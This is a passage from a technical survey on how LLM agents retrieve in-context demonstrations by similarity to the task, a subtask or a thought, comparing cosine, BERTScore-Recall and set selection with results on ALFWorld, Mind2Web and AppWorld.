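# Retrieving in-context demonstrations for LLM agents by similarity to the task, subtask or thought

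## Agents, demonstrations and similarity search

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text, the prompt. An LLM agent calls such a model repeatedly to choose actions in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house, and adds the result of each action to the prompt before the next call. Agents tend to do better when the prompt also includes a demonstration, which is a solved example for the model to imitate, such as the record of an earlier successful run. If a few hundred records are stored, only a handful fit into the prompt, and a program has to pick them. It usually does so with a similarity search, which compares a text from the current run with texts from the stored runs and returns the runs whose texts are most similar.

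### The agent loop

Most of these agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out for the model PaLM-540B. At each step of a loop, the model writes a thought, which is a line or two of reasoning in ordinary language, and then an action, which the program carries out. The environment then returns an observation. A thought does not change the environment, but it matters because it stays in the prompt, where it can hold a plan or a note on what has gone wrong.

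*TRAD* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on searching by thought, gives the example of a household task, putting a vase on a cabinet. The agent might first think that vases usually stand on shelves, and so choose the action "go to shelf 1". The observation lists what is there. If it includes a vase, the agent can then "take vase 2 from shelf 1" and "put vase 2 in/on cabinet 5". When an action fails, the observation is only "Nothing happens".

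Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write the loop as a formula:

(rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | p, q, hₜ), where hₜ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here r is a thought, a is an action, o is an observation, and the subscripts count the steps. The general prompt p describes the environment and its rules and usually holds the demonstrations. The task is q, and hₜ is the history so far. The sign ~ means that the model samples the next thought and action from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. The environment then returns oₜ₊₁, the history grows by one step, and the program calls the model again. The complete history of a run is called its trajectory.

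The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program sends p, q and the history with every call. A demonstration of 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for, therefore adds 75,000 input tokens over a run of 15 steps. Providers may discount some of these through prompt caching, which reuses earlier processing when the beginning of a prompt is unchanged.

Some agents depart from the formula. The agents in *Back to the Definition* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, see only the last two steps of their history in household and shopping tasks. Agents also don't need a new thought for every action. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to skip the thought when earlier ones still sufficed. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the reasoning text by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks,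 with about the same success rate. Methods that search by the latest thought are poorly suited to agents that skip thoughts, since many steps have no new thought to search with.

### Why the choice of examples matters

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Its parameters don't change, so what it learned is lost once the examples are removed. For an ordinary question-and-answer task, the model samples an answer y from P(y | C, x), where x is the new question and C is a string of solved examples. The agent formula has the same form, with the examples included in p.

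Early users of GPT-3, the 2020 model that made in-context learning widely known, drew their examples at random. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, showed how much accuracy depended on the draw. When GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative, five random draws gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions from the dataset Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 46.0% correctly when its examples were the ten stored questions closest in meaning to the one asked, and 31.0% when they were the ten farthest.

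For each new question, their method retrieves the nearest neighbours from the training data and uses them as the examples. On the full Natural Questions test, this raised accuracy from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6%. As the number of stored questions grew from 1,000 to 70,000, accuracy rose with retrieval but hardly changed with random examples. The order of the examples affected accuracy by only about one point on this dataset.

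Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because a fair number of stored questions must nearly repeat the test questions. Copying the answer of the nearest stored question, without a language model, was already right 24.0% of the time. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.ICL*, later checked this by hand on the same dataset and found that when the retrieved answer matched the correct one, the two questions usually meant the same thing. But copying doesn't explain all of the gain. In the film review experiment, a vote among the retrieved labels did no better than chance (50.2%), yet GPT-3 reached 92.0% with those same examples, against an average of 88.0% with random ones. Luo and colleagues also found that retrieval helped on datasets where the retrieved answers matched the correct one about as often as chance would predict. It helped even a model whose training had already included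 the stored examples.

Agents are also sensitive to the examples in their prompts. For each type of task in the household game of the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues wrote three trajectories and made six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair. With the same model and games, success ranged from 48% with the worst set of prompts to 71% with the best. These examples had already been coarsely selected by hand. As *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) points out, both examples in a prompt always came from the same type of task as the test game, so a heating task got heating examples. Similarity search automates this matching and makes it more specific.

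### Measuring similarity

To compare texts by meaning, a program first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers. A small neural network called an encoder does the conversion, and its training places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. The common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The invented embeddings below have three entries each, while real ones have hundreds.

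| Text | Embedding | Length | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: put a clean mug on the shelf | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | |
| Stored task A: wash a cup and put it on a shelf | (6, 0, 8) | 10 | 28/30 = 0.93 |
| Stored task B: put a mug on the desk | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Stored task C: look at a book under the lamp | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0/9 = 0 |

For task A the sum is 2·6 + 1·0 + 2·8 = 28, and the product of the lengths is 3·10 = 30. Task A ranks first, although its embedding is much longer than the query's, because the cosine does not depend on length. Straight-line distance would have put B first (1.4 for B, 7.3 for A). If the program first scales every embedding to length one, the two measures always give the same ranking.

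The full procedure has four stages:

1. Embed the pool. For every stored trajectory, the encoder converts one chosen text, the retrieval key, into an embedding. In the simplest case the key is the task description. This happens once, in advance.
2. Embed the query. The same encoder converts the corresponding text from the current run.
3. Take the top k. The program computes the cosine between the query and each stored key and keeps the k highest. (Some methods instead choose the k demonstrations jointly, as a set that covers what the task needs.)
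4. Insert the results. The program copies the demonstrations that belong to those k keys into the prompt.

The search compares only the keys, but the model receives the solutions attached to them, and the procedure doesn't check that similar keys have similar solutions. In the table, A and B score almost the same, but in a run of task B the agent never goes to a sink. Luo and colleagues give an example from arithmetic: a barn holds chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the problem is to find how many there are of each. A standard search may well return texts about the animals and their legs, when a useful example would be another problem with two unknowns. For agents, Zhou and colleagues use the term "plausible example" for a demonstration whose task reads like the current one but whose solution is different.

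The choice of encoder also affects results. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues got 57.5% with a general-purpose encoder, slightly worse than the 59.2% from random examples. Accuracy rose to 62.4% when they trained the encoder further to judge whether sentences match in meaning. Luo and colleagues found that BM25, an older formula that scores weighted word overlap without using embeddings, also beat random selection. They then trained an encoder on the examples that had helped the language model, which added 1.3 points on average with one example in the prompt, but only 0.2 with several.

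### Four choices an agent adds

In the experiments on questions and reviews, each example is a short input-output pair, and the program picks its examples once. An agent's run takes many steps, each of which depends on the state left by the previous one. *Learning to Retrieve Navigable Candidates for Efficient Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which studies agents that follow written directions through a building, argues that isolated input-output pairs are therefore not enough. The designer of an agent has to decide four more things.

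One design choice is which text to use as the search key. The task description is available before the run starts, but it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. A subtask is narrower, and the latest thought is narrower still. A system can also combine several texts. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) takes the query from the agent's context at a given step.

Designers also have to choose how much of a trajectory to show. A whole trajectory shows how the parts of a task fit together, but it includes many steps that are irrelevant to the current one. A snippet of a few consecutive steps is relevant and uses few tokens, though it shows little about how the task ends.

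A program can search for demonstrations once and keep the result for the whole run, search again for each subtask, or search at every step. Frequent searches suit small pieces of a demonstration, since each piece has to be useful only until the next search.

The last choice is where to put the demonstrations in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put whole trajectories near the beginning, before the task. They put snippets at the very end, after the history, reasoning that LLMs give extra weight to the most recent text. At each step, a new snippet replaces the previous one.

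*OS-Marathon* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through long, repetitive jobs, combines these choices. At every step, the action the agent plans to take serves as the search key, and the search returns one demonstrated step along with its neighbours, including screenshots. A short written overview of the whole demonstration stays in the opening instructions so the agent can keep track of the full job.

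### What the benchmarks count

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on these choices, and their scores do not mean the same thing.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a simulator of household chores into a text game. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, do so after cleaning, heating or cooling it, put two objects somewhere, and examine an object under a lamp. The agent first has to find the object, which can mean opening one drawer after another. The training set has 3,553 tasks. Most papers that test LLM agents on ALFWorld report the share of 134 test games, set in unfamiliar rooms, that the agent finishes. Each game is worth about 0.75 percentage points, so a three-point lead amounts to four games.

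*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with recordings of people carrying them out in 7.3 actions on average. At each step the agent must name an element of the page and an operation, such as a click or some text to type. Step success is the share of steps on which both are right, while whole-task success requires every step to be right. On familiar websites, the best model of 2023 got 52.0% of the steps right but only 5.2% of the tasks. If every step were an independent 52% chance, the model would complete fewer than 1% of average-length tasks. Short and easy tasks presumably lift the figure. Three test sets measure generalisation to new tasks on familiar websites, to new websites, and to new subject areas.

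These scores come from recorded browsing sessions. The agent gets the correct history before each step, so its mistakes never carry forward, but taking a different route to the same goal counts as a failure. The scores are weak evidence of how well agents browse now. The agent in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) finished more than 88% of 66 hard Mind2Web tasks on live websites, which is a different test from the recorded one.

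AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. The agent writes Python code that operates them through 457 application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands an app offers to other programs. *Position* (2026), a paper on LLMs that keep evolving after training, reports that tasks use an average of 1.8 apps and 9.5 APIs, with the output of one call often used in the next. Automatic tests check that the agent made the changes the user wanted and no others.

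AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each of which is a request template with three variants. Task goal completion is the percentage of tasks solved, and scenario goal completion is the percentage of scenarios with all three variants solved. An agent that solved only two variants of every scenario would score 67 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The normal test set has 168 tasks, and the challenge set has 417 tasks involving apps absent from the training tasks.

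The strongest models have little room left to improve on AppWorld. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 solves 91.1% of tasks in a plain ReAct loop, though the small open model Qwen3.5-9B solves only 46.2%. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o, a far weaker model than GPT-5.5, and a demonstration has much less room to help an agent that already solves nine tasks in ten. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that alters the tasks so that the agent has to consult a simulated user. Their best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 48.6%.

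Three other benchmarks appear less often. HotpotQA questions require information from two or more Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. In WebShop, the agent buys a product to fit a written request. The score is the average share of the requested attributes that the purchase has, while the success rate counts only purchases that meet every requirement. In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers questions about a database by writing queries and reading the results, and a question counts as solved when the final query retrieves the right data.

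## Choosing whole trajectories by the task description

Task-level retrieval is the most direct way to apply similarity search to an agent. Before the run starts, a program searches once, using the task description as the query, and copies one or more complete trajectories into the prompt, where they stay until the run ends. The drawback is that two tasks with similar descriptions can need very different steps.

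### From retrieved plans to retrieved trajectories

Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022), in *LLM-Planner*, used this kind of search to retrieve plans. Their agent was a simulated robot in ALFRED, the household-chore benchmark that ALFWorld turns into text. GPT-3 wrote a plan for each instruction as a list of subgoals, such as finding a potato, picking it up and going to the microwave. Separate software turned the subgoals into movements. The prompt held nine example plans from a pool of 100. To pick them, a program embedded every instruction with BERT, a small language encoder, and took the plans whose instructions were closest to the new one in straight-line distance. If the task is to cook a potato, a plan for cooking an egg should then rank above a plan for cleaning a plate.

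Song and colleagues tested the search on the pool itself, having GPT-3 plan each task using examples from the other 99. With retrieved examples, 40.6% of the plans matched the correct plan exactly, compared with 17.5% with random examples. The pool covered seven types of task. If these were about equally common, nine random examples would include just one or two of the right type, which probably accounts for much of the gap. On validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms, at least 46.6% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 15.4% of the tasks.

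A plan also leaves out what the agent will see along the way. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synapse*, therefore retrieved complete trajectories of observations and actions for agents that operate web pages. The code of a single web page can fill a prompt, so their program first cut each observation down to a few elements of the page. On Mind2Web it kept five elements of the current page and three of each earlier one, while the previous best method had kept 50. The share of observations that still contained the element the agent needed fell from 86% to 53%, but accuracy rose, and the prompt now had room for several trajectories.

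The search works slightly differently on each of two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ is a collection of short tasks on simplified web pages, such as entering a date or deleting a file in a terminal. The retrieval key is the task description joined to the content of the opening page. The pool covers 48 kinds of task, with five keys for each, taken from different random versions of the page. The program finds the three nearest keys and picks the most common kind of task among them. If two belong to entering a date and one to clicking a button, it puts all the stored trajectories for entering a date into the prompt. On Mind2Web, the key consists of the website's name, its subject area and the task description, and the program uses the trajectories with the nearest keys directly.

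With GPT-3.5, Synapse succeeded in 99.2% of its runs across 64 kinds of MiniWoB++ task. For the 16 kinds that had no demonstrations of their own, the agent used demonstrations from similar tasks, such as another email task with a similar inbox. The search also replaced the work of assigning examples to each task by hand, which people had done for an earlier agent. But MiniWoB++ is an easy test of the search, because most new tasks closely resemble one in the pool. Zheng and colleagues report that wrong matches caused failures on only one kind of task, in 2% of that task's runs.

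### Cosine similarity, token matching and set selection

Gupta and colleagues tried three ways of choosing trajectories on AppWorld, each using the task statement as the key. One is the usual cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new task's statement and a stored one. Each embedding represents a whole statement as a single vector, so it can lose details such as a second app.

BERTScore-Recall (BSR) compares the statements token by token. An encoder gives each token its own embedding, which depends on the words around it. For every token of the new task, the program finds the most similar token in the stored task. It then averages these best matches:

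BSR(x, z) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, zⱼ)

The new task x has n tokens, xᵢ is the embedding of its i-th token, and zⱼ is the embedding of the j-th token of the stored task z. The score is called "recall" because it measures how much of the new task the stored one covers. Extra material in the stored task does not lower the score.

Cosine similarity and BERTScore-Recall both rate every stored task separately. Set selection rates a whole set Z of stored tasks at once:

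SetBSR(x, Z) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over z in Z of [ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, zⱼ) ]

Each token of the new task now takes its best match from any demonstration in the set. A second demonstration raises the score only if it matches some token better than the first one did.

Suppose the new task is "Pay Ana on Venmo and play jazz on Spotify", and the prompt has room for two demonstrations. To keep the example short, the table gives similarities for only four words of the task. These similarities are invented.

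| Word in the new task | A: Pay Ben on Venmo | B: Send Ben money on Venmo | C: Play rock on Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Venmo | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| play | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Spotify | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average (BSR) | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

Ranking picks A and B. Both are about payments, so the agent gets no example of playing music. As a set, A and B score 0.60, the same as A alone, because B matches no word better than A does. Set selection picks A and C, which together score (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.85.

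Checking every possible set would take too long in a large pool, so the program starts with the best single candidate and keeps adding whichever one raises the score most. This doesn't always find the best set, but it guarantees a score within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee holds because the score is submodular, which means that a candidate never raises the score more after the set has grown than it would have before. If no candidate raises the score further and the prompt still has room, the program starts covering the task afresh.

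*Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, introduced these two token-based methods for tasks with one input and one output. In its example, a user asks to add a meeting with Jim and his manager to a calendar. Cosine similarity returned two near-identical requests for a meeting with Jim alone, and neither showed the model how to look up a manager. Set selection replaced one of them with a request for a meeting with Doug and his boss.

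The main tests were in semantic parsing, which means translating a request into a formal program or query. Given eight examples in the prompt, OpenAI's code model Codex averaged 20.7% accuracy when they were chosen at random, 53.4% with cosine similarity, 61.2% with BERTScore-Recall and 70.3% with set selection. The differences were largest when the test requests combined familiar elements in new ways. On one such set of calendar requests, accuracy was 11.9% with cosine similarity, 31.5% with BERTScore-Recall and 61.2% with set selection. Reversing BERTScore-Recall's comparison, to score how much of the stored request appeared in the new one, lowered Codex's overall average to 54.3%.

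Set selection can also reduce accuracy. On school maths problems, it scored slightly lower than ranking by BERTScore-Recall (67.4% against 68.1%). On film review classification, it cut a smaller model's accuracy from 90.9% to 61.5%, while random examples gave 86.9%. Gupta, Gardner and Singh note that searching for uncovered details makes each example less relevant. Classifying a film review takes a single judgement, so covering more details probably helps little.

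They also note two limits of token matching. It is very slow on long texts because it compares every token with every other, and it can only cover what the text states. Task statements are short enough to avoid the first problem. The second remains because someone who asks an agent to pay a friend is unlikely to mention logging in or finding the friend's account.

### How much selection adds on AppWorld

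Gupta and colleagues expected set selection to suit agents, whose tasks usually have several parts. They gave GPT-4o up to two trajectories from a pool of 141 earlier runs by a GPT-4o agent on other AppWorld tasks. The table shows the results on the 168 tasks of the normal test set. "Solved repeatedly" is the share of tasks that the agent solved in several runs. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent solves all three variants of the request.

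| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Solved repeatedly (%) | Scenarios solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed, hand-written | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random agent trajectory | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One, by cosine | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| One, by BERTScore-Recall | 61.0 | 52.4 | 44.6 | 13.5 |
| Two random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
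| Two, by cosine | 63.7 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
| Two, by BERTScore-Recall | 64.9 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
| Two, chosen as a set | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

From no demonstration to the best pair, the share of tasks solved rises by 30.7 points. Half of that (15.5 points) comes from having any demonstration at all, even a fixed one that a person wrote. Replacing it with a random trajectory from the agent's own runs adds 8.3 points. The hand-written trajectory is a simplified one, so a real run may show the agent more of what it will meet. Choosing the most similar trajectory by cosine adds 5.1 points, which is eight or nine tasks. The set of two adds the last 1.8 points, about three tasks. (The paper's introduction puts the lead of the most similar trajectory over the fixed one at 16 points, but the scores in its table differ by 13.4.)

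The last gain is hard to interpret because the number of trajectories, the similarity measure and the selection method all change at once. The two pairs chosen by token matching give a cleaner comparison. Ranking by BERTScore-Recall gives 64.9% and set selection gives 65.8%, a difference of one or two tasks. BERTScore-Recall also has no clear advantage over cosine similarity here, since it does worse with one trajectory and only slightly better with two.

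A second trajectory chosen by cosine similarity doesn't help, perhaps because the two nearest stored tasks are often variants of one request, like the two payments in the example above. The pool's 141 trajectories come from only 48 scenarios, each with up to three variants of the same request.

Using the most similar trajectory instead of a random one improves consistency more than average success. It raises the share of tasks solved repeatedly by 13.6 points and the average share solved by 5.1 points. With a random trajectory, the agent evidently solved many tasks in one run and failed them in another. This may be because a relevant demonstration shows the agent which APIs to use, whereas an irrelevant one leaves it to find them by trial and error.

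The scenario score also rises, from 37.5% with a random trajectory to 44.6% with the most similar one and 53.6% with the set. Set selection scores 3.6 points higher than the ranked pair, but that is a difference of only two of the 56 scenarios. The improvements beyond a single random trajectory account for 22% of the total gain in tasks solved, but 45% of the gain in tasks solved repeatedly and 42% of the gain in scenarios.

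Runs also get shorter, from 21.9 steps without a demonstration to 11.5 with the set, which partly offsets the longer prompt.

The benefit is smaller on AppWorld's challenge set, whose tasks involve apps that appear nowhere in the pool. The agent solved 38.7% of these tasks with the set of two and 33.6% with the fixed trajectory, a lead of 5.1 points instead of 15.2. Some benefit is unsurprising, because much of the work is the same in every app. For example, the agent has to read the documentation of an API before calling it and go through results page by page.

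### When similar tasks need different solutions

Mind2Web is a harder test of the search. Of its 1,341 test tasks, 912 come from subject areas that the pool doesn't cover. Zheng and colleagues measured step success with retrieved trajectories and with a fixed set used for every task. Zhou and colleagues later reran Synapse, also with GPT-3.5, and got slightly different results. The distances in the table are Zheng and colleagues' averages between the new tasks and the retrieved ones.

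| Test set | Distance | Step success without → with retrieval, Zheng and colleagues (%) | The same, Zhou and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 17.0 | 29.2 → 30.6 | 28.9 → 30.6 |
| New websites | 24.3 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 22.1 → 23.4 |
| New subject areas | 32.9 | 26.2 → 26.4 | 26.5 → 25.9 |
| All | not given | not given | 26.4 → 26.6 |

Retrieval adds between one and two points when the pool covers the website or at least its subject area. On new subject areas, the two papers report effects in opposite directions. Differences of 0.2 and 0.6 points are good evidence that retrieval stops helping there, but weak evidence that it does harm. Averaged over the three test sets, Synapse led the previous best method by almost ten points, but only about one of them came from retrieval. The rest came from shorter observations and from showing complete trajectories.

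Zhou and colleagues blame plausible examples, whose tasks read like the new one but have different solutions. In one of their cases, the task was to look up the pollutants in New York City, and the right action was to type "New York" into a text box. The search returned three tasks that also involved New York, but in two of them the user had chosen the city by clicking a link or button. Synapse failed to type the right text.

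In another of their cases, the retrieved examples were a bad match. The task was to search a parenting website for good sources of potassium for toddlers. Retrieval returned trajectories about puzzles for ages 14 and up, children's books by J. K. Rowling and organic dog food, and the agent clicked on the wrong element. A program could catch some bad matches like these by rejecting any stored task beyond a certain distance from the new one. That wouldn't work for the New York tasks, because a plausible example is close to the new task by definition.

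Models also tend to copy the trajectories in their prompt, good or bad. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) compared a model's outputs with a set of stored trajectories. 16.3% of the outputs matched one of them when the prompt contained only the problem, and 34.3% did when it also contained the trajectories. The prompt gave no scores, and the model did not favour the better trajectories. Matches with the lowest-scoring one rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while matches with the highest-scoring one rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%. If web agents behave the same way, an agent that sees two clicks where it needs to type is likely to click.

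Matching by task works better when the pool contains runs of the same kind of task. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and its stored games cover all of them. In tests with GPT-4 by Zhou and colleagues, a ReAct agent finished 93.8% of games with two retrieved trajectories, 90.6% with fixed hand-written ones and 89.8% with random ones. The difference between retrieved and random trajectories was about five games. Retrieved trajectories had their largest lead over fixed ones on the simplest type of task, putting an object somewhere. The agent finished 91.7% of these games with retrieved trajectories and 77.8% with fixed ones. Many of the failures on this type came from looking in the wrong place or misusing an object, such as trying to put something into a closed safe.

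Similarity search is unnecessary when there is one stored run for every task. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra, looks up a successful episode by task name and inserts it once, before the first decision. To discourage copying, the prompt includes a note that the demonstration comes from a different episode and an instruction to follow its order and geometry instead of its coordinates. Over 42 episodes, a written record of this kind reduced dropped objects from 26 to 17 and collisions between the robot's two arms from 6 to 0. The AppWorld prompt of Gupta and colleagues includes a similar warning that email addresses and access tokens in the demonstrations are no longer valid.

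### Trained retrievers and topic coverage

An embedding search finds texts with similar meanings, although what matters is whether an example helps the model. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever called EPR on that directly. They started from training examples with an input x and a known correct output y. For each one, a program collected 50 candidates whose outputs resembled y. A language model then scored each candidate e by the probability of the correct output when e was in the prompt:

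s(e) = P(y | e, x)

The five best candidates became positive examples and the five worst became negative ones. Two small encoders, one for new inputs and one for stored examples, learned from these to place an input close to the examples that help with it. The language model scores candidates only during training, so searching afterwards is as fast as with ordinary embeddings. With the small model GPT-Neo, EPR beat the best alternative on all three semantic parsing datasets, scoring 31.9% against 26.0%, 64.2% against 57.0%, and 54.3% against 51.4%.

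EPR still scores each example separately, so it can return near-duplicates. Its performance also depends on which model did the scoring. When Gupta, Gardner and Singh compared the methods, an EPR retriever trained with GPT-Neo beat cosine similarity by 9.5 points on GPT-Neo but only 5.1 on the much larger Codex. Set selection, which needs no training, beat cosine similarity by 16.9 points on Codex. The similar retriever that Luo and colleagues trained also gained very little when the prompt held several examples.

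Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, look for coverage as well, but of topics instead of tokens. Their method, TopicK, favours examples on topics that the question requires and the model knows poorly:

r(x, d) = Σₜ needed(t) · covered(t) / known(t)

The sum runs over all topics t. A small network estimates how much question x needs each topic and how much example d covers it. The last term, known(t), is the model's accuracy, without examples, on stored questions about the topic. After each choice, the program gives credit only for topics that earlier choices left uncovered. It also adds some cosine similarity to the score.

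This addresses a weakness of token matching, which can miss a topic that a question requires but doesn't name. On six datasets of question answering and logical inference, TopicK modestly outperformed set selection, by 0.7 to 3.0 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.2 to 1.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Both methods would need changes before they could choose trajectories for agents. EPR's score relies on there being one correct output, but an agent can often complete a task through many different sequences of actions. TopicK requires a measure of how well the model does without examples, which for an agent would mean running it on every stored task. On AppWorld, Gupta and colleagues used general-purpose encoders and left a search designed for agents to future work. They also point out that a search by task description can't use the full solution stored with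 each task, because the new task has no solution yet to compare it with.

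## Choosing demonstrations for each subtask

A plan-and-execute agent can search for demonstrations by subtask instead of by the whole task description. A planner, usually a single call to a language model, first writes a list of subtasks. Before each subtask, a program searches the pool for similar ones, and then an executor, itself a ReAct agent, carries the subtask out. A single run can therefore draw on parts of several stored tasks, even if no stored task resembles the new one as a whole. Relying on a planner also means that a bad plan can spoil the run.

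### From a plan to a set of searches

Gupta and colleagues built an agent of this kind for AppWorld. Their planner receives the task, a description of each app and four example plans. Each subtask it writes must be clear to the executor on its own, without phrases such as "previous list". Results pass from one subtask to the next through named variables in a shared Python session. The executor also receives the whole plan and a summary of the code from earlier subtasks, which is much shorter than the full history.

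In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to publicly request $13 on Venmo from a friend, Stacy, with a note about yesterday's meal. The plan has three subtasks, followed by a line that marks the task as complete. The table shows what a search could return for each subtask. The login match comes from a demonstration printed in the paper, and the other two are invented.

| Subtask in the new plan | Retrieved subtask | Stored task it belongs to |
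|---|---|---|
| Log in to Venmo and save the access token | Log in to Venmo and save the access token | Comment on and like recent payments from coworkers |
| Find Stacy in the user's Venmo contacts and save her ID | Find Marco in the user's Venmo contacts and save his ID | Send Marco $40 for concert tickets |
| Create a public request to Stacy for $13, with a note | Create a private request to Lena for $25, with a note | Ask Lena for her share of the electricity bill |

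A search by task description could easily miss the coworkers task, which has nothing to do with requesting money, even though its login subtask is worded exactly like the new one. Close matches like this are probably common because the planner imitates the wording of the stored plans in its prompt.

The executor receives each retrieved demonstration with the stored task and its full plan, which show where the subtask fit. This adds some text, but a subtask trajectory is still much shorter than a complete one.

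### The test on AppWorld

Gupta and colleagues built the pool by running the plan-and-execute agent on training tasks and keeping the runs that passed AppWorld's automatic tests. This gave them 134 tasks with 833 subtasks, an average of 6.2 per task. The program ranked the stored subtasks by BERTScore-Recall against the text of the current subtask. It searched separately by task statement to choose the planner's four example plans.

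Subtask demonstrations improved the plan-and-execute agent, and more of them fit in the prompt than whole trajectories would have. But the agent never performed as well as the ordinary ReAct agent, which does not plan first and is given whole trajectories.

Gupta and colleagues think the likely reason is that the planner writes its plan before the agent has observed anything, so the plan may be wrong. The stored coworkers task may be an example. Its second subtask is to use the Venmo access token to get a list of coworkers from the Phone app, which looks like a mistake because an access token normally works only for the app that issued it.

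The experiment does not test this explanation. The two agents differ in whether they plan, how much history they see and how long their demonstrations are. The paper doesn't report how many plans were wrong, or how well the executor does with a correct plan. Some failures could have a different cause, such as a summary that leaves out a detail the next subtask needs. The result is evidence against this design with GPT-4o, but only weak evidence on whether a subtask's wording is a good retrieval key.

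### Changing the plan during the run

If early planning is the problem, the agent could revise its plan as it goes, as Song and colleagues' household robot did when it got stuck. The agent could then run a new search for each revised subtask, using a key that reflects what it has seen. Several studies of web agents have tested re-planning, but without retrieving demonstrations for the subtasks.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *WebDART*, running the same GPT-4o agent with and without re-planning on long, tedious web tasks. On a simulated shopping site, re-planning raised success from 18.8% to 26.5% and cut the average number of navigation steps from 32.9 to 18.2. On the three other sites, success rose by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. In one task, the agent had to count a user's submissions in each forum. It first planned to go through every forum in alphabetical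 order, but switched to using a list of all the user's submissions once it saw the link on their profile page.

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. Success rose from 43.6% to 53.9% when their planner rewrote the plan after every action, but the planner had also received extra training on examples of re-planning, which may account for some of the gain. They note that re-planning this often is slow. Breaking a task down further only when the executor runs into difficulty takes less computation. *ADaPT* (2023) did this and outperformed earlier methods by up to 28.3 points on ALFWorld.

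Re-planning can also make an agent less consistent. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of 158 hard web tasks. With a fixed list of subtasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5.7% of the tasks at least once, and succeeded in 53% of its attempts at those tasks. When it wrote a new list at every step, it solved 9.5% at least once, but succeeded in only 39% of its attempts at them. Multiplying these figures gives overall success rates of 3.0% with a fixed list and 3.7% with re-planning, so re-planning was still slightly ahead. The agents that re-planned often repeated actions in a loop, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as done too early. The comparison is not entirely fair to re-planning, because those agents planned and acted in a single call, while the fixed plans came from a separate planner.

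### Choosing example plans by their structure

Better examples for the planner might also lead to better plans. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs by the wording of the task, which can return examples that seem relevant. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compare the plans themselves in *TopoSem*. They were building an assistant for online sellers, whose requests often sound alike but need different combinations of API calls.

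Their method, TopoSem, treats a plan as a graph. Each node is an API call with a text that describes the request, and an arrow between two nodes means that one call uses the other's output. The distance between two plans is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into the other by adding, removing or replacing parts. Replacing one call with another costs

1 − (0.5 · similarity of the request texts + 0.5 · same API)

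where the last term is 1 if both calls use the same API and 0 otherwise. Suppose that two plans differ in a single call, and that the two request texts have a similarity of 0.8. The distance is 0.1 if the API is the same and 0.6 if it is different. The formula exp(−(distance + 0.01)) turns these distances into similarities of 0.90 and 0.54.

TopoSem trains an encoder on pairs of requests with known plans, so that requests with similar plans get similar embeddings. It can then search for examples using only the text of a new request, which has no plan yet. It retrieves the ten nearest examples, groups them by similarity and keeps one from each group.

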